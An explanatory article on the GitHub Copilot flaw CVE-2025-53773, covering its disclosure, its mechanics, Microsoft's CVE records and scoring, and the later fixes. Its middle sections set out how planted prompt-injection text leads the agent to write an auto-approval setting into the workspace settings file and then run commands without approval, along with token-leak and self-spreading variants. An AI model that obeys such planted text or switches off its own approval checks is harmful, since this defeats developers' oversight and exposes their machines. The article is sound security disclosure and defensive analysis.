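# The GitHub Copilot flaw CVE-2025-53773 and its disclosure on Embrace The Red

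## Embrace The Red, Copilot's agent mode and prompt injection

CVE-2025-53773 is a security flaw in GitHub Copilot, the AI programming assistant from Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub. The security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed it on 12 August 2025 in *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He showed that instructions planted in material Copilot reads, such as a source code file, could make it change one of its own settings, stop asking the developer for permission and run commands on the developer's computer. He had reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June, and Microsoft fixed it in its August security update.

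A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Each entry has its own number, made up of a year and a serial number, so that vendors, researchers and administrators know they are discussing the same flaw. In the title of his post, Rehberger classes this flaw as remote code execution, which means an attacker can run commands of their choice on someone else's computer.

### Rehberger and the Month of AI Bugs

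Rehberger has worked in security testing for more than twenty years, much of it in red teaming, which means attacking an organisation's systems with its consent to find weak points before real attackers do. According to the *Speaker Profile* from the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, he set up a red team in Microsoft's Azure Data division, built another at Uber and went on to direct the one at the games company Electronic Arts. He has also contributed to ATT&CK and ATLAS, two catalogues of attack techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE.

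He blogs under the name wunderwuzzi on *Embrace The Red*. The earliest posts, from late 2018 and 2019, cover topics such as using stolen browser cookies to get into cloud accounts. In 2020 he wrote a long series on attacking machine-learning systems and a post on a remote code execution flaw in an extension for the same editor involved in the Copilot case. Since spring 2023, most posts have been about language models. One from May 2023 covers instructions hidden in YouTube transcripts, and one from October 2024 covers hijacking an Anthropic model that operates a computer.

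The Copilot post belongs to a series he ran through August 2025. He wrote in Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) that the series was meant to raise awareness of security vulnerabilities in agentic AI systems, especially coding agents. A coding agent is an AI model with tools to read files, edit them and run commands while working on software. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. The Copilot post is number 12, and others cover Cursor, Devin, Claude Code, Google Jules, Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf. A later conference paper, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), reports that the series produced over two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities.

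Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, wrote about the series halfway through the month in *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025). He observed that in several of the attacks, as in the Copilot case, the attacker changed the agent's own settings by using its permission to write files. He also noted that an alarming number of vendors had not fixed the reported problem after 90 or 120 days. Because Rehberger looked for failures and published the ones he found, the series shows that the weakness was widespread, but not how often an attack on any given product would succeed.

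### How agent mode works

Rehberger demonstrated the flaw in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), but Microsoft's official record of the flaw names only Visual Studio. These are different Microsoft programs, and Copilot works in both. The *Visual Studio Code FAQ* describes VS Code as a streamlined editor for quick cycles of writing, building and debugging code, and it runs on macOS, Linux and Windows. Visual Studio is a full development environment, which according to Computerworld combines design, code analysis, debugging, testing and deployment tools.

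In the spring of 2025, Copilot's chat panel in VS Code offered three modes. Ask mode answered questions, edit mode changed files but ran no commands, and agent mode worked as a coding agent, choosing and using tools over several steps. Microsoft first offered agent mode in February 2025 to people using the test version of VS Code. It reached the ordinary version with release 1.99, which GitHub (2025) announced on 3 April, though at first users had to switch it on themselves. Microsoft's *Agent mode for every developer* (2025) records that by 19 May developers could also use it in Visual Studio and several other companies' editors.

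Two accounts from inside the company explain the machinery. One is Nikolic (2025), in *Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)*. The other is GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, a security assessment that GitHub Security Lab (2025) publicised on 25 August. Put together, they give this sequence:

1. The user types a request, for example a question about an issue on GitHub. An issue is a bug report or suggestion attached to a software project.
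2. VS Code builds a prompt for the language model. It contains the request, an outline of the project, some facts about the computer such as its operating system, and a description of every tool available.
3. The model returns either a finished answer or a tool call, which is a piece of text naming a tool and filling in its inputs. For the question about the issue, this would be a call to the tool that fetches issues.
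4. VS Code runs the tool. If the tool needs the user's permission, VS Code asks for it at this point.
5. VS Code adds the tool's output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which returns another tool call or an answer. The loop goes on until the model returns an answer.

Some of the tools come with VS Code. They search the project, read and edit files, fetch web pages and run commands in the terminal, the window where a developer types instructions to the operating system. Others come from extensions or from MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections.

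The model only produces text. Actions on the computer happen only when VS Code carries out a tool call, so a check at step 4 can stop a bad action whatever the model has written. The danger arises at step 5, because the text of the issue, which a stranger may have written, is now in the same conversation as the developer's request.

### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI model reads, written so that the model follows it as an instruction. It is indirect when the text arrives through files, web pages or tool results rather than from the user. The Copilot flaw depends on indirect injection, since the attacker doesn't type prompts into the developer's Copilot.

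VS Code sends the system's standing instructions, the user's words and the output of tools to Copilot's servers in separate, labelled fields. But as GitHub explains, the servers then combine them into a single text before the model processes it. A database language such as SQL has a fixed grammar that a program can use to keep commands apart from data, but a prompt doesn't. The labels survive only as more text, so the model must have learned in training to follow them.

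GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found that, as of mid-2025, a tool's output could lead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to do something quite different from what the user had asked. The models often ignored a malicious instruction at first, so an attacker had to reword it. The Stack reported that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted best but could still be tricked reliably. VS Code also ran the models at a temperature of 0, which makes a model answer the same prompt in much the same way each time. This helps with programming, but it also means that an injection that works once will probably work again.

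In a later paper, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation based on how a model internally represents who is speaking. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the labels for different speakers (user, tool and so on) and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. When they then ran it on text whose style and label disagreed, the classifier identified text that sounded like a user's request as the user's, even when it was labeled as a tool's output. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest.

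These experiments did not involve Copilot, and models do resist many injections. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, a standard injection succeeded in at most 2 percent of attempts against most models, but in 26 percent against one small model. Ye and colleagues argue that a model can resist by recognising where the text came from, which would protect it against any wording, or by recognising a familiar type of attack, which fails once an attacker writes something new. They argue that current defences rely largely on the second method, which fits GitHub's experience that rewording helped. Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of the software security foundation OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

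If nobody can rely on the model to refuse, safety depends on what VS Code lets a tool call do.

### Which actions needed permission in mid-2025

An agent uses an approval prompt to ask the user's permission before it takes a sensitive action, such as running a command. Microsoft announced in *Agent mode* (Nikolic, 2025) that every tool call would need the user's approval, except calls to built-in tools that only read. GitHub's assessment and Rehberger's post together show that practice did not always follow this rule.

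| Action in VS Code | Approval prompt by default? |
|---|---|
| Read a file | No |
| Edit a file in the project | No; the user could keep or undo the change afterwards |
| Fetch a web page | Yes, unless the address matched a list of trusted sites |
| Open a page in the built-in browser | No, until GitHub's assessment led to a fix |
| Run a terminal command | Yes |
| Install an extension | Yes |
| Use a tool from an MCP server | Yes, though the user could save the approval |

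Editing a file is not a read-only action, so under the announced rule Copilot should have asked the user for approval first. Embrace The Red reports that Copilot instead created and changed files in the project without approval and wrote the changes to disk at once, which GitHub confirmed. VS Code displayed each change with buttons to keep or undo it, but the file had already changed by then, and pressing "keep" did nothing. GitHub described this as intentional, because the agent is meant to work through many files step by step. The design is defensible for ordinary program code, since a bad edit usually does no harm until somebody runs the code. But if another program is watching the file, the change can take effect before the developer has looked at it.

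GitHub thought that asking users to approve everything would be tedious, and VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns of approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly approve commands pay less attention to them. Microsoft already knew that hostile text from the web could be used for prompt injection. On 12 June 2025, seventeen days before Rehberger's report, it released VS Code's *May 2025 (version 1.101)* (2025), which added a warning about prompt injection to the approval prompt for fetching web pages. The same release let users switch off the tools for editing files and running commands, but by default Copilot could still edit files inside the project without asking.

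Visual Studio followed a similar rule. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot asks before it runs a terminal command or uses a tool that isn't built in.

### Settings inside a project, and the one that turned approval off

VS Code stores two main kinds of settings in plain text files. User settings apply to every project a person opens on a computer. Workspace settings apply only to one project and are stored in that project's folder, in .vscode/settings.json. They override user settings where the two conflict.

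Projects can carry their own settings for convenience, since a team may want everyone to hide the same folders or format code the same way. VS Code's *User and workspace settings* explains that a settings file stored with the project is shared with everyone who works on it. A file inside a project can therefore change how the editor behaves for anyone who opens the project, and anyone who can write to the project can write to that file.

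VS Code already had safeguards against part of this risk. Some settings name a program for the editor to run, such as the setting for the location of the version-control tool Git. An attacker who could change these through a project could make the editor run a program of their choice, so VS Code ignores them in a workspace settings file and accepts them only from the user. A broader safeguard, Workspace Trust, lets a developer open an unfamiliar project in a restricted mode, which limits certain settings and, as GitHub points out, disables Copilot's chat extension. A developer must therefore trust a project before using Copilot on it, but that decision doesn't cover web pages or issues that the agent reads later.

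The setting that Rehberger used was introduced in the same release that brought agent mode to the stable version of VS Code. VS Code's *March 2025 (version 1.99)* (2025) describes it as an experimental option that approves all tools automatically. Rehberger calls this "YOLO mode", after "you only live once". VS Code has since adopted the nickname, and its *Manage approvals and permissions* lists a /yolo command that skips the prompts for a single session.

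Such an option was useful because an agent that stops for permission can't be left to work alone. The developers had tested theirs on a standard set of programming problems in a configuration that needed no user input. They also warned that with the setting on, "you will not have the opportunity to cancel potentially destructive actions". For people who wanted to allow every tool all the time, Nikolic recommended running the agent in a container, an isolated environment that keeps most of its actions from affecting the rest of the computer.

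The warnings assumed that a person would turn auto-approval on, and even when one did, they didn't work very well. VS Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) reports that users had been enabling the setting "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences", some because they mistakenly believed they needed it for a narrower feature that approves terminal commands.

The option was labelled "experimental", which in VS Code marks features for early adopters that may change or disappear. Even so, Embrace The Red reports that it was present by default in a normal installation on Windows, macOS and Linux, without a test version. It also took effect when set in the workspace settings file, which Copilot could edit without asking.

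## How the demonstrations turned off Copilot's approval prompts

Rehberger's attack needed two tool calls from Copilot. One edited a settings file, which Copilot could do without asking. The other ran a command, which normally needed the developer's permission. As Rehberger described it on Embrace The Red, the chain works like this:

1. Copilot reads planted text in a source code file, a web page, a GitHub issue or the output of a tool.
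2. The model follows the text and calls the tool for editing files, which adds the auto-approval setting to the workspace settings file. If the project has no such file, the tool creates one.
3. The tool saves the edit to disk at once, without an approval prompt.
4. VS Code reloads the settings file, as it does after every change, and auto-approval is now on.
5. The model calls the terminal tool, and VS Code runs the command without asking the developer.

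The attack works only if the model follows the planted text at steps 2 and 5, and it may refuse. The other steps rely on ordinary software working as designed. Once the setting is in the file, VS Code stops showing approval prompts, regardless of why the file was edited. The planted text can also include different commands for different operating systems, because VS Code gives the model the name of the computer's operating system.

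### Two design faults

The attack depends on two design faults, and fixing either one stops it. Copilot could write to files in the project without approval, and VS Code accepted the auto-approval setting from one of those files.

If VS Code had asked before saving the edit, a developer who had only wanted some code explained would have seen a request to change an approval setting and could have refused. If VS Code had accepted the setting only from a place where Copilot couldn't write, Copilot's edit to the project's file would have had no effect, and the terminal command would still have brought up an approval prompt.

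Moving the setting out of the agent's reach doesn't depend on the developer's attention, but it protects only that setting. Rehberger found other files in the project that Copilot could use to run code. One defines the project's tasks, which are commands the editor runs for jobs such as building a program. Copilot could also add malicious MCP servers. Rehberger also noted that developers often use several agents whose configuration files are in the same project folder, so one agent could loosen another's permissions. An approval prompt before every edit would cover all these cases, but only if the developer reads it.

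Rehberger recommended both remedies when he found the same two faults in Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon. In Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, he says he advised Amazon to make Kiro ask developers before writing files to disk and to move sensitive options from the project to the user's profile.

Moving the auto-approval setting to the user's profile makes it safer only if the agent can't write there either. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes a coding agent from Sourcegraph that kept its list of pre-approved commands in the user settings. Amp could edit files outside the project without asking, so Rehberger could still make it change the list. Copilot could also edit the user settings when Michael Stepankin tested it for GitHub. By the time GitHub published his findings in August 2025, VS Code no longer let the agent edit files outside the project.

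### Why "keep or undo" came too late

The "keep" and "undo" buttons couldn't stop the attack, because the agent made its next tool call without waiting for the developer's decision. In Stepankin's test, the attacker's program started before he could respond or review the edit.

Pressing "undo" restores the old settings file but doesn't reverse a command that has already run. According to *Review and revert agent changes*, in Microsoft's current VS Code documentation, VS Code still saves edits before the user reviews them, and even restoring the whole project to an earlier checkpoint doesn't reverse completed terminal commands or network requests. The documentation treats approval before an edit as a separate control.

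Microsoft's VS Code tutorial *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* gives the opposite impression. It states that the agent has only proposed its changes and that "they are not saved until you explicitly accept them". A developer who believed this would expect a suspicious change to the settings to have no effect until they pressed "keep".

The researchers differed on how easily a developer would notice the attack. Stepankin thought the edited file made it easier to notice than two other attacks he had found, which leaked data without changing any files. Persistent Security, a firm that found the flaw independently, argued in its *Part III* that the user probably wouldn't realise what had happened in time, because Copilot's log hides the change until Copilot has applied it. Both can be right, since a developer may easily notice the change afterwards but too late to stop it.

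### What Rehberger showed

For his main demonstration, Rehberger put the instructions in a source code file. When he then asked Copilot about the file in the chat panel, the calculator opened. He published one video of this on Windows and another on macOS. Security researchers often use the calculator in demonstrations because it is harmless and easy to see. An attacker who can start one program without permission can usually start others. Rehberger chose a source code file because it was easiest to test with, but he argued that instructions in a web page or in data from an MCP server would also work.

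In another demonstration, Rehberger made Copilot download malware that connected the computer to a remote server from which an attacker could send it commands. He calls a computer taken over in this way a "ZombAI", after the "zombies", or hijacked computers, that make up a botnet. He argued that the same access would let an attacker install ransomware or programs that steal information. He also used the settings file to turn the editor's colour scheme red, a harmless way to show how much of the editor Copilot could change.

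A developer might spot instructions written as a comment in the code, so Rehberger also tried invisible text, made of special characters that the editor doesn't display but a language model can read. The attack worked several times, but less reliably than with visible text. He reported that models often refused such instructions, that some models weren't vulnerable to them, and that VS Code usually warned the user about the unusual characters.

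How well invisible text works depends on the model and its provider. At the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, Rehberger said that Google's Gemini 2.5 was very good at reading hidden characters and that Gemini 3 was "exceptional", according to heise online's *39C3*. Google hadn't filtered out these characters before they reached the model, whereas OpenAI had. A newer model can therefore be easier to attack this way, because it reads the hidden text better.

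### Stepankin, Vervier and Marzouk

Stepankin's attack ran a command without turning on auto-approval. He planted instructions in a GitHub issue and asked Copilot about it. Copilot then edited the entry in the user settings that tells VS Code how to start GitHub's MCP server, giving it a command that opened the calculator. VS Code immediately reloaded the entry and ran the command. Going by dates in his test material, he ran the experiment in late May 2025, about a month before Rehberger's report to Microsoft.

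This route doesn't change the approval setting, so protecting that setting alone would not have stopped it. Stepankin identified the automatic saving of edits as the core issue and described Rehberger's attack as another way to exploit it.

His two data-leak attacks got around the approval prompts without changing Copilot's settings. In both, instructions in an issue made Copilot read a file containing the user's GitHub access token, which works like a password, and send the token to an outside website in a web address. One attack exploited a faulty check that accepted the attacker's address as a trusted site. The other used VS Code's built-in browser, which at the time opened outside pages without requiring approval.

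Markus Vervier of Persistent Security found an attack much closer to Rehberger's. The firm planted its instructions in a README, the file that introduces a project, and left the rest of the project clean. The developer only had to open the project and ask Copilot to review the code. Copilot read the README, changed the settings to allow commands without approval and opened the calculator. The trigger is realistic because a developer may well ask for such a review before knowing whether to trust a project. Vervier, who announced the write-up on Mastodon as marver, told readers to install the patch immediately.

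Persistent Security used Claude Sonnet 4 for its main demonstration and reported that the attack also worked with GPT-4.1, Gemini and other models. The attack still worked when the firm disguised the instructions, for example by translating them. The firm reported that Copilot could also make unauthorised changes to configuration files in edit mode, and potentially in ask mode, though the attack was most immediate in agent mode.

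The firm describes the mechanism less precisely than Rehberger does. Its simplified example uses a different name for the approval setting than Rehberger's post and the VS Code release notes do, and the firm acknowledges that the real attack took more persuasion than the example shows. It offered readers the full test project on request.

Rehberger also credited Ari Marzouk, who seemed to have found the flaw in parallel. Marzouk then examined many AI-equipped editors, and The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that his attacks combined prompt injection with the editors' legitimate features. In the attack most closely related to the Copilot flaw, the agent changes an ordinary editor setting, and the editor then runs the attacker's code during normal use. This attack can work without changing the agent's own permissions.

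### How often the attack would work

Several people working separately reached the same result, so the flaw was clearly not limited to one computer or model. But none of them published a success rate. Rehberger reported that his invisible version worked "multiple times" without giving the number of attempts, and Persistent Security listed the models on which its attack had worked but not how often it failed on each. Researchers can show that an attack is possible by rewording the text until it works, but to measure its success rate they would have to fix the wording in advance, run it many times on different projects and models, and count the failures.

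The security company Tenable describes a similar test in *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*. It hid instructions in the name of a file, and Copilot read the name because its prompt listed the project's files. Any message to Copilot, even a greeting, could then make it send the contents of another file to an outside website, though the attack didn't always succeed.

VS Code's low temperature setting makes a successful attack easier to repeat, but mainly when the rest of the prompt stays the same. Another developer would have a different project open and ask a different question, so the model would receive a different prompt. The published demonstrations don't show how well the same planted text would work in those conditions.

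Without a success rate, it is hard to estimate how many developers an attacker could reach. The rate matters less for judging the design, because approval prompts exist for the occasions when the model does something it shouldn't. At the congress, Rehberger said, "The model is not a trustworthy actor in your threat model." One successful run is enough to show that a manipulated model could turn off the approval prompts.

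### Instructions that spread from project to project

Rehberger argued in his original post that the flaw made an "AI virus" possible. Developers constantly copy projects from one another through GitHub. An attacker who took over one developer's computer could plant the same instructions in that person's other projects and upload them. The next developer to open one of those projects with a vulnerable agent would be attacked the same way.

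Rehberger built a working version, which he described in *AgentHopper* on the last day of his August series on Embrace The Red. Planted text makes the coding agent download and run a program, which looks for other projects on the computer, inserts the text into them and uploads the changes to GitHub. The text contained separate instructions for Copilot, Amp, Kiro and Amazon Q Developer, so that an infection could pass between developers who used different agents. Rehberger wrote the program with Gemini's help and found it "seemingly quite easy".

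Persistent Security proposed a different mechanism, in which Copilot copies the instructions into other files while it edits code or writes documentation. The firm published a video showing the text pass from a submodule, a project nested inside another, into the main project. This version requires the model to follow injected instructions each time the text is copied, whereas AgentHopper requires this only once on each computer because an ordinary program does the copying.

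Neither demonstration shows how far such an infection would spread. Rehberger gave AgentHopper a safety switch that required his approval before each project was changed, and he published only after the companies had fixed all four vulnerabilities. An infection would also need permission to upload changes from the victim's computer. He therefore advised developers to protect their access keys with a passphrase and to turn on branch protection, which restricts who can change a project's important versions and how.

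The Copilot attack needs a developer to fetch an infected project and use an agent on it, and the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), lists user interaction as a requirement. Persistent Security compared the danger to Melissa, Code Red and SQL Slammer, outbreaks from around the turn of the century, and wrote that these had spread without user intervention. That was true of Code Red and SQL Slammer, which attacked vulnerable servers directly, but Melissa, like the Copilot attack, relied on users, who had to open an infected document.

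## What Microsoft recorded and what it changed

Microsoft knew about the problem before Rehberger reported it. According to Embrace The Red, the company reproduced his attack, asked follow-up questions and told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue and would patch it by August. Rehberger doesn't say whose report came first. It may have been Stepankin's work for GitHub or Persistent Security's June report to Microsoft and GitHub.

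| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27–28 May | Stepankin tests Copilot for GitHub |
| June | Persistent Security reports its version of the attack |
| 29 June | Rehberger reports his |
| 9 July | Microsoft reserves the number CVE-2025-53773 |
| 7 August | Microsoft releases VS Code 1.103 |
| 12 August | Microsoft publishes the CVE and a patch for Visual Studio, and Rehberger publishes his post |
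| 25 August | GitHub publicises Stepankin's assessment |
| 11 September | Microsoft releases VS Code 1.104 and publishes CVE-2025-55319 |
| 11 November | Microsoft publishes three CVEs for ways around a protection added in 1.104 |

Microsoft released a patch in August, 44 days after Rehberger reported the flaw, which is quick compared with the vendors Willison criticised. But the patch was for Visual Studio, and Rehberger had demonstrated the attack in VS Code.

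### What the CVE record contains

Microsoft wrote most of the CVE Program's entry, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). It lists the affected product as Visual Studio 2022, from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. It doesn't mention VS Code or give a version number for Copilot.

Microsoft classed the flaw as command injection, number 77 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of software fault. In ordinary command injection, a program builds a command from outside text without neutralising characters that have a special meaning, so part of the text runs as a command. Copilot's model followed instructions in ordinary language, so filtering out special characters would not have stopped the attack. The label therefore describes the result better than the cause. For a related flaw in November, Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot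 and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) used a newer category, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output".

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added its own assessment on 13 August, one day after publication. It recorded no known exploitation, judged that attackers couldn't automate the attack and rated the technical impact as total. An assessment made that early is little evidence of what attackers did later. CISA's scale also has a level for flaws with a public proof of concept, which might have suited this one, since Rehberger had published his explanation and videos the day before.

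As of June 2026, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio*, a page on the flaw by the security company STAR Labs, still listed no known exploits. It also cited EPSS, a statistical forecast that put the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days at about 2.6 percent, higher than for 83 percent of the vulnerabilities EPSS covers.

### How the score comes to 7.8

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard formula for rating a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. Microsoft chose a rating for each question below, and each rating has a fixed weight in CVSS 3.1.

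| Question | Microsoft's rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: how does the attacker reach the flaw? | Local | 0.55 |
| Attack complexity: does success need special conditions? | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges: does the attacker need an account? | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction: must somebody else do something? | Required | 0.62 |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | High | 0.56 |
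| Loss of availability | High | 0.56 |

Microsoft also rated the "scope" as unchanged, meaning that the damage stays under the same security authority as the flawed program. For such flaws the formula is:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.873
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835
- Base score = 5.873 + 1.835 = 7.708, which CVSS rounds up to 7.8

Microsoft's advisory *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes the flaw as "remote" in its title but scores the attack as "local". It explains that "remote" refers to the attacker's location, while the attack itself takes place on the victim's machine. Under CVSS, an attack through an infected document is also local, even when the sender is far away, because it begins when the victim opens the file.

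That comparison fits a developer who downloads an infected project and asks Copilot to review it, but it fits less well when Copilot fetches a malicious web page or GitHub issue during a session. Changing only the attack vector from local to network raises its value from 0.55 to 0.85. Exploitability then rises to 2.835 and the sum to 8.708, which rounds up to 8.8. This one debatable choice changes the score by a full point, although both scores are in the CVSS "high" range.

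The formula also barely accounts for the possibility that the model may not follow the planted instructions. The closest metric is attack complexity, which is "high" when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. Microsoft rated it "low"; a "high" rating would have made the score 7.0. Microsoft's choice is hard to check because nobody had published a success rate.

### Which product the August patch fixed

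Persistent Security also demonstrated its attack in VS Code and said that both VS Code and Visual Studio were vulnerable, but it described Microsoft's patch as one for Visual Studio. Rehberger wrote that Microsoft's August security release had fixed the flaw, without distinguishing between the two programs.

Microsoft has not changed the list of affected products since. It revised the advisory on 5 and 8 September 2025, but only to add and update an acknowledgement. The CVE Program's entry still listed only Visual Studio after an update in February 2026.

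The omission matters to companies that use CVE numbers to decide what to update. Tenable's *Security Updates for Microsoft Visual Studio Products (August 2025)* (2025) describes a check for this CVE in Nessus, its vulnerability scanner. Nessus reads the version number the installed program reports and recommends updating Visual Studio 2022 to 17.14.12, so a company that relied on this check would have learned nothing about its copies of VS Code.

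Microsoft released VS Code 1.103 five days before the patch. VS Code's *July 2025 (version 1.103)* (2025) describes a new dialog that asks the user to trust an MCP server the first time it starts after a change. The dialog should have interrupted Stepankin's attack, which changed the command that started such a server. Rehberger's attack relied on editing the workspace settings file, and the release notes describe no approval prompt for such edits.

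On 25 August, GitHub wrote that approval for edits to sensitive files was "coming soon" and already available in Insiders, the test version of VS Code. The existing block on edits outside the project didn't cover the workspace settings file.

Neither the advisory nor the release notes show what the August patch changed in VS Code, if anything. Microsoft may have blocked the attack in a minor update or in the Copilot extension without describing the change. That would fit Rehberger's statement that the flaw was fixed. The protection Microsoft did describe reached ordinary VS Code users on 11 September, thirty days after Rehberger publicly explained the attack.

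### What VS Code 1.104 changed

Since VS Code version 1.104, the agent has had to ask before editing certain files. According to the release notes, the default list covers common system folders, files outside the project and "dotfiles", typically configuration files whose names begin with a full stop. GitHub (2025) announced the change the next day and noted that users can choose which files need confirmation. The protection includes the workspace settings file, so Copilot can no longer change the approval setting there without asking.

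This addressed the first of the two design faults, Copilot's ability to write to such files without approval. The second was that VS Code accepted the auto-approval setting from a project's own file, and the release notes don't mention any end to that. Instead, Microsoft added what the notes call a "deservedly scary-looking warning", which appears the first time auto-approval is about to take effect and lets the user turn it off. If a planted setting got past the approval prompt, the warning would give the developer another chance to stop the attack. A developer who had already accepted the warning for their own work would presumably not see it again.

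Microsoft also renamed the setting and didn't carry over the old values, so anyone who wanted auto-approval had to turn it on again. It did this to turn auto-approval off for people who had enabled it carelessly or by mistake. The change disabled any copy of the old setting that an attacker had already planted in a project, though a new attack could use the new name.

### CVE-2025-55319

With VS Code 1.104, Microsoft published *Agentic AI and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), its advisory for CVE-2025-55319, a flaw in VS Code versions before 1.104.0. Microsoft scored the flaw 8.8, with the same ratings as CVE-2025-53773 except for a network attack vector. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 9.8 because it rated the attack as needing no user interaction, according to data published with the CVE Program's record of the same title (2025).

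The second CVE may cover the VS Code half of Rehberger's flaw. Both entries describe command injection through an AI agent, and the fixed version is the one that introduced approval for sensitive files. Microsoft reserved the second number about three hours after it published the first CVE, but that timing is weak evidence because large software companies reserve CVE numbers all the time.

Microsoft's advisories for CVE-2025-53773 and CVE-2025-55319 don't mention each other, and they credit different people. Microsoft thanks Rehberger, Vervier and Marzouk for the first, and Tarek Nakkouch, Ruben Gutierrez of the broadcaster Sky, and Talon Uptain for the second. It was updating the credits for CVE-2025-53773 that same week, so it could easily have named Rehberger on the other advisory if it considered the two flaws the same. It also rated exploitation "more likely" for CVE-2025-55319 and "less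 likely" for CVE-2025-53773.

Whether or not the flaws are related, developers needed VS Code 1.104 to get the documented protection against Rehberger's attack. The product details in these records are sometimes imprecise. For example, the CVE Program's entry lists every version of VS Code from 1.0.0 as affected, although Microsoft added agent mode only in 2025. The earlier record's omission of VS Code is therefore weak evidence that the program was safe.

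### Ways around the new approval prompt

Researchers soon found gaps in the protection for sensitive files. GitHub's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025) explains that a manipulated agent could still edit the workspace settings file without the usual check. The fix made VS Code guard new files the same way it guards changes to existing ones. Rehberger had already pointed out in August that Copilot would create the settings file if a project didn't have one.

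This flaw is CVE-2025-62222. Its CVE Program entry, *Agentic AI and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), has the same title as the entry for CVE-2025-55319 but lists a different product, the Copilot Chat extension for VS Code.

On the same day, Microsoft (2025) disclosed a path traversal flaw, in which an attacker writes a file path that leads outside the permitted folder. To exploit another bypass, CVE-2025-62453, an attacker with access to a project had to place a malicious file there and wait for the user to ask Copilot to review it.

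| CVE | Product named | Fixed in | Microsoft's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53773 | Visual Studio 2022 | 17.14.12 | 7.8 |
| CVE-2025-55319 | VS Code | 1.104.0 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2025-62222 | Copilot Chat extension | 0.32.5 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2025-62449 (path traversal) | Copilot Chat extension | 0.32.5 | 6.8 |
| CVE-2025-62453 | VS Code | 1.105.0 | 5.0 |

CVE-2025-62453 starts in much the same way as Persistent Security's demonstration, with a planted file and a request for a review. Microsoft gave this flaw a lower score, 5.0, because it decided that the attacker needed an account with access to the project and that only integrity was at risk.

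The similar CVE entries are easy to confuse. In May 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues attributed the settings-file attack to CVE-2025-62222 in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*. That CVE concerns the same file, and its record names the VS Code extension, unlike the record for CVE-2025-53773. But Rehberger disclosed his attack under CVE-2025-53773, and CVE-2025-62222 covers a gap in a protection that ordinary VS Code users didn't have when he reported the attack. Liu and colleagues also wrote that the attack needed no user interaction, whereas Microsoft lists user interaction as required for both flaws.

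### The controls in late 2026

VS Code still asks for approval before the agent edits sensitive files, but Microsoft warns in *Secure development with AI in VS Code* that this protection has limits. It covers supported edits, so a terminal command or another tool may still change a protected file. Modes that approve actions automatically can also bypass it.

Users now choose a permission level for each session. VS Code's documentation describes these options:

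- Manual permissions, the default, asks about actions that the user's settings or saved approvals don't already allow.
- Assisted permissions has a language model judge each tool call and asks the user about any call it doesn't approve. Microsoft warns that the model can make mistakes.
- Allow all runs every tool call without asking.

Sessions that run in a worktree, a separate working copy of the project, always use Allow all. A worktree keeps the agent's changes apart from the developer's files, but it doesn't limit what a command can access on the computer.

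Users can also turn on auto-approval for every project at once with the setting that Microsoft renamed in 2025. It is off by default, and VS Code's *AI settings reference* warns that it "disables critical security protections". The documentation doesn't say whether VS Code still accepts this setting from a project's own file.

Microsoft has moved some narrower permissions out of the project. In current Copilot sessions on the developer's own machine, VS Code takes saved approvals for terminal commands and web addresses from the user settings, not the workspace settings. An older type of session, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, still supports some approvals stored with the project.

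Workspace Trust still keeps agents out of untrusted projects, but deciding whether to trust a project now matters more because MCP servers defined in its files can then start without separate confirmation. Microsoft therefore advises developers to check those files and the project's tasks before trusting it.

VS Code can also run the agent's terminal commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses they can reach. The sandbox still applies when the user has turned off approval prompts, so it could limit the damage from an attack like Rehberger's. But it is off by default, and once on, it blocks outgoing network traffic only if the user configures it to. It also doesn't cover the agent's built-in file tools, according to VS Code, so the edit to the settings file would still depend on the approval prompt.

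A container can hold the whole development environment, including the agent's tools. In its 2025 assessment, GitHub recommended containers and Codespaces, its service for working on a virtual machine in the cloud. How well a container protects the developer's computer depends on which files and networks it is configured to access.

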